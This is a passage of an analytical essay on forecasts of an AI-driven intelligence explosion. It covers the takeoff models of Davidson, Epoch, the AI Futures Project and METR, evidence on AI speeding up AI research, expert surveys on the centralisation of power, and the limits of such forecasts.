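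With his original settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds AI's effects on the wider economy, which feed back into AI progress. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to model the time after full automation well. A leader would be most likely to pull away from its rivals during that period.

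Davidson and Houlden studied that later period for Forethought, asking whether better software could make progress accelerate without any more computing power. They estimated *λ*/*β* mainly from how quickly the computing power AI needs for the same performance has fallen. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, their combined total starts to grow at AI's rate.

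In the AI Futures Project's current model, a single leading developer goes through three stages. AI automates all of the developer's coding, then matches its best human researcher, and then improves until it far exceeds the best people at nearly every mental task. The third stage depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, the developer runs short of computing power for experiments, so choosing them well matters more than writing code faster.

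In the model's median case, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would in less than three. He raised his own estimates to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out automated chip production and the automation of the wider economy. In 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time developers need to train a new AI system before they can benefit from better software, which slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat.

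METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to 8. In this version, AI never automates all of the research work, so people remain a bottleneck. If AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly, human researchers can spend their time on the rest and get 1/(1 − *f*) times as much done. That is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%.

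METR's model excludes self-driven acceleration by design, and is meant to predict when AI will automate research, not how long the takeoff will last afterwards. Even so, its median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Growth in computing contributes more to this than growth in labour. The world could therefore get extremely powerful AI within a decade even without self-driven acceleration.

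### Chips count for more than staff

METR's model splits research effort into labour and computing, and under its assumptions computing matters much more. Across the ranges METR considers plausible, doubling a project's computing raises its research output by 43% to 84%, while doubling its human staff raises it by only 7% to 27%. These ranges are educated guesses, but if they are about right, a project with more chips should beat a rival with more researchers. That would strengthen cloud companies and any government that can block chip exports.

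Under the same ranges, software alone is unlikely to set off an explosion. If AI labour rose with *A* while computing stayed constant, only the exponent on labour would matter, and its ratio to *β* would be between about 0.1 and 1.2, almost always below 1. However, METR leaves out improvements in research taste, which the AI Futures Project expects to drive the fastest takeoffs. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is therefore about how quickly AI learns to choose good experiments.

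### One actor at a time

None of these calculations determines which actor gains decisive power. Davidson's model and GATE combine the efforts of many developers, and the AI Futures model tracks the staff and computing of one. With a single *A* in the equation, the models cannot represent a rival catching up, stealing the software or forming an alliance. Conclusions about power require further assumptions, such as how many developers there are and what they keep secret.

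When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the model in December 2025, he wrote that he did not expect any company to lead by as much as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The model includes only one company, so this expectation must be his own judgement.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no state slowing it down. This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, but it means the forecasts aren't evidence that regulators will act too late.

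In a July 2026 interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. He worries about concentrated power for a separate reason, which is that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's and so may gain far more capable systems than the public can use or even knows about.

### Two rivals three months apart

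A simple calculation brings a second actor back in. If two developers follow the same path and one is ahead in time, its advantage in capability is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as a rival three months behind. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it 2³, or 8, times as capable.

Those multiples do not translate directly into power. Suppose they refer to effective compute and the follower's AI can automate half of all AI research. Under METR's assumptions, a leader with 1.19 times as much effective compute could automate 51% to 53%, and one with 8 times as much could automate 62% to 80%. AI would make the follower's researchers twice as productive, and those of the leader with 8 times as much compute 2.6 to 5 times as productive. This is a large advantage, but it might not be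 enough to overrule everyone else.

The factor of 8 also requires the follower to stay three months behind while progress becomes twelve times as fast. In Kokotajlo's corrected model of technological leads, a fixed stock of secret ideas would not be enough to maintain that gap. The lead would shrink from three months to about a week, and the leader would still be only 1.19 times ahead.

The follower may also have more computing power. If *λ* is 0.5, a developer with four times the research effort improves twice as fast as a rival with equally good software. If the follower could keep improving twice as fast as a leader whose capability doubled every month, it would close an eightfold gap in about three months.

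An agreement to slow down could make a later race faster, because the stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime. Kokotajlo said in the July interview that if such a deal collapsed, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it. With *λ* at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort would make software improve ten times as fast. He would therefore want any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal broke down.

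### What speed does to laboratories and governments

Better software also has to produce results outside the computer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one idea at a time. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one agent identifies the best available idea 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess. The better agent can be at most nine times as fast, however difficult the problem. If half of all ideas would work, it is only 1.7 times as fast.

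Slow experiments delayed every agent. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. In a digital setting, compulsory approvals also cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligent agent spent most of its time waiting.

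If real research works like this, people who run laboratories, test sites and licensing offices could keep considerable influence over a faster rival. But the simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, and a capable AI might find a quicker experiment or replace the test with a calculation. Luuk accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital fields such as hacking.

Fast progress also shifts power between institutions, because some can speed up more easily than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happen in ten years, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people can't think ten times as fast, the paper also describes the reverse scenario, in which technology changes at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

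Under such conditions, an organisation with a fixed timetable loses influence to one that can decide in an afternoon. The US medicines regulator, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. A chief executive or a president has no such rule, so a faster takeoff tends to favour them over agencies, courts and legislatures, even if nobody changes the law.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

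By autumn 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research, but there was no clear sign of runaway progress. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August. If Claude did that share instantly and people had to do the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast by METR's formula. Doubling the pace would take 50% automation. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, and Cunningham and colleagues judged in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, was not yet self-sustaining.

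The calculation is rough because humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that automating research may not speed up progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, developers may need more AI labour just to keep up their current pace.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times. A survey about seven months earlier had a median of 1.25 times, but it covered heavy users of the company's coding tool, so the two groups may not be comparable.

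People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask employees how much AI speeds them up.

Kokotajlo settled on a current speed-up of 2. He assumes that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that AI can replace a leading developer's programmers once the speed-up reaches 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. It would take about 13 months starting from the Anthropic employees' figure and about 44 from the lowest METR figure. Counting from summer 2026, AI would reach that point between autumn 2027 and spring 2030, so whether Trump or his successor is president at the time depends on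 the starting figure.

AI models also show early signs of progress on research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions on tasks whose answers the testers could check. In much real research, the answers can't be checked until years later.

The best evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development would come from developers' internal records, such as who wrote which code and how long each project took. Outsiders can't see most of these records, so a few companies would probably know before any government if this feedback loop became self-sustaining.

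### What experts fear and whom they hold responsible

Researchers can ask experts about power directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

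The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first assumed that companies and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and then assumed that both would take practical, cost-effective ones. The four highest-rated risks had nearly equal ratings.

| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
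|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. They also expected centralisation to be harder to reduce than competition. One participant said that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their advantage.

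The 18% also covers outcomes in which no one gains decisive power by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies much richer at everyone else's expense could therefore give a high figure without expecting anyone to overrule a government.

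The experts placed most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations), typically scoring both groups 4 or 5 out of 5. They gave ordinary users and people affected by AI much lower scores for responsibility, but considered them the most vulnerable. They agreed particularly strongly that AI users are extremely vulnerable to centralised power.

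The survey's measure of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm, so a high score for regulators doesn't show that experts expect them to win a confrontation with a developer. Saeri and colleagues warn that regulators and developers could fail together, since competition discourages developers from being careful and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules.

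The surveyed experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing or data. This fits poorly with METR's model, in which computing contributes far more to research than staff do. If the model is right, chip and cloud owners have more influence over the transition than the experts' answers suggest. The survey also grouped data and computing suppliers together, which may have hidden a difference between them.

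The sample is another limitation. Some participants nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks in their own field. People who specialise in a danger may think it more likely than others do. In earlier studies, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. In its 2025 results, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median expert expected AI to affect society by 2040 as much as a "technology of the century". The experts differed greatly on particulars. A quarter put the chance of AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The panel's headline result doesn't show who would gain power, because a technology of the century could strengthen one company,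 several states or nobody in particular.

### How far to trust the forecasts

AGI hasn't arrived, so forecasters can't yet check their predictions of it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts did no better than non-experts. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not do as well on an unprecedented event, and knowing how AI works is a different skill from forecasting.

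Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of all human occupations, it was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the time needed for adoption explains some of the 69-year difference but probably not all of it.

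The models have similar weaknesses. A single person or team usually builds each one, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. METR notes that changing one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures model, which controls how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks, can move the model's forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The project attributes the change mainly to better modelling rather than new evidence. The earlier model had in effect left out *β*, so software in that model never became harder to improve.

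In 2026 the project estimated the date in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can do, the speed-up in coding and AI companies' revenue. The results were similar, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged they might have subconsciously favoured figures that confirmed their existing views.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. Predictions about power could have an even stronger effect. If officials believe that the first company to automate its research will dominate everyone else, they have a reason to take control of that company early, so a forecast of corporate power could lead to a state project.

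Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies. A survey about power could ask, for example, how likely one developer is to control more than half of the world's AI computing in 2030 if Congress requires licences for frontier models, and how likely that is if it doesn't. Within a few years, researchers could score the answers for whichever condition came true.
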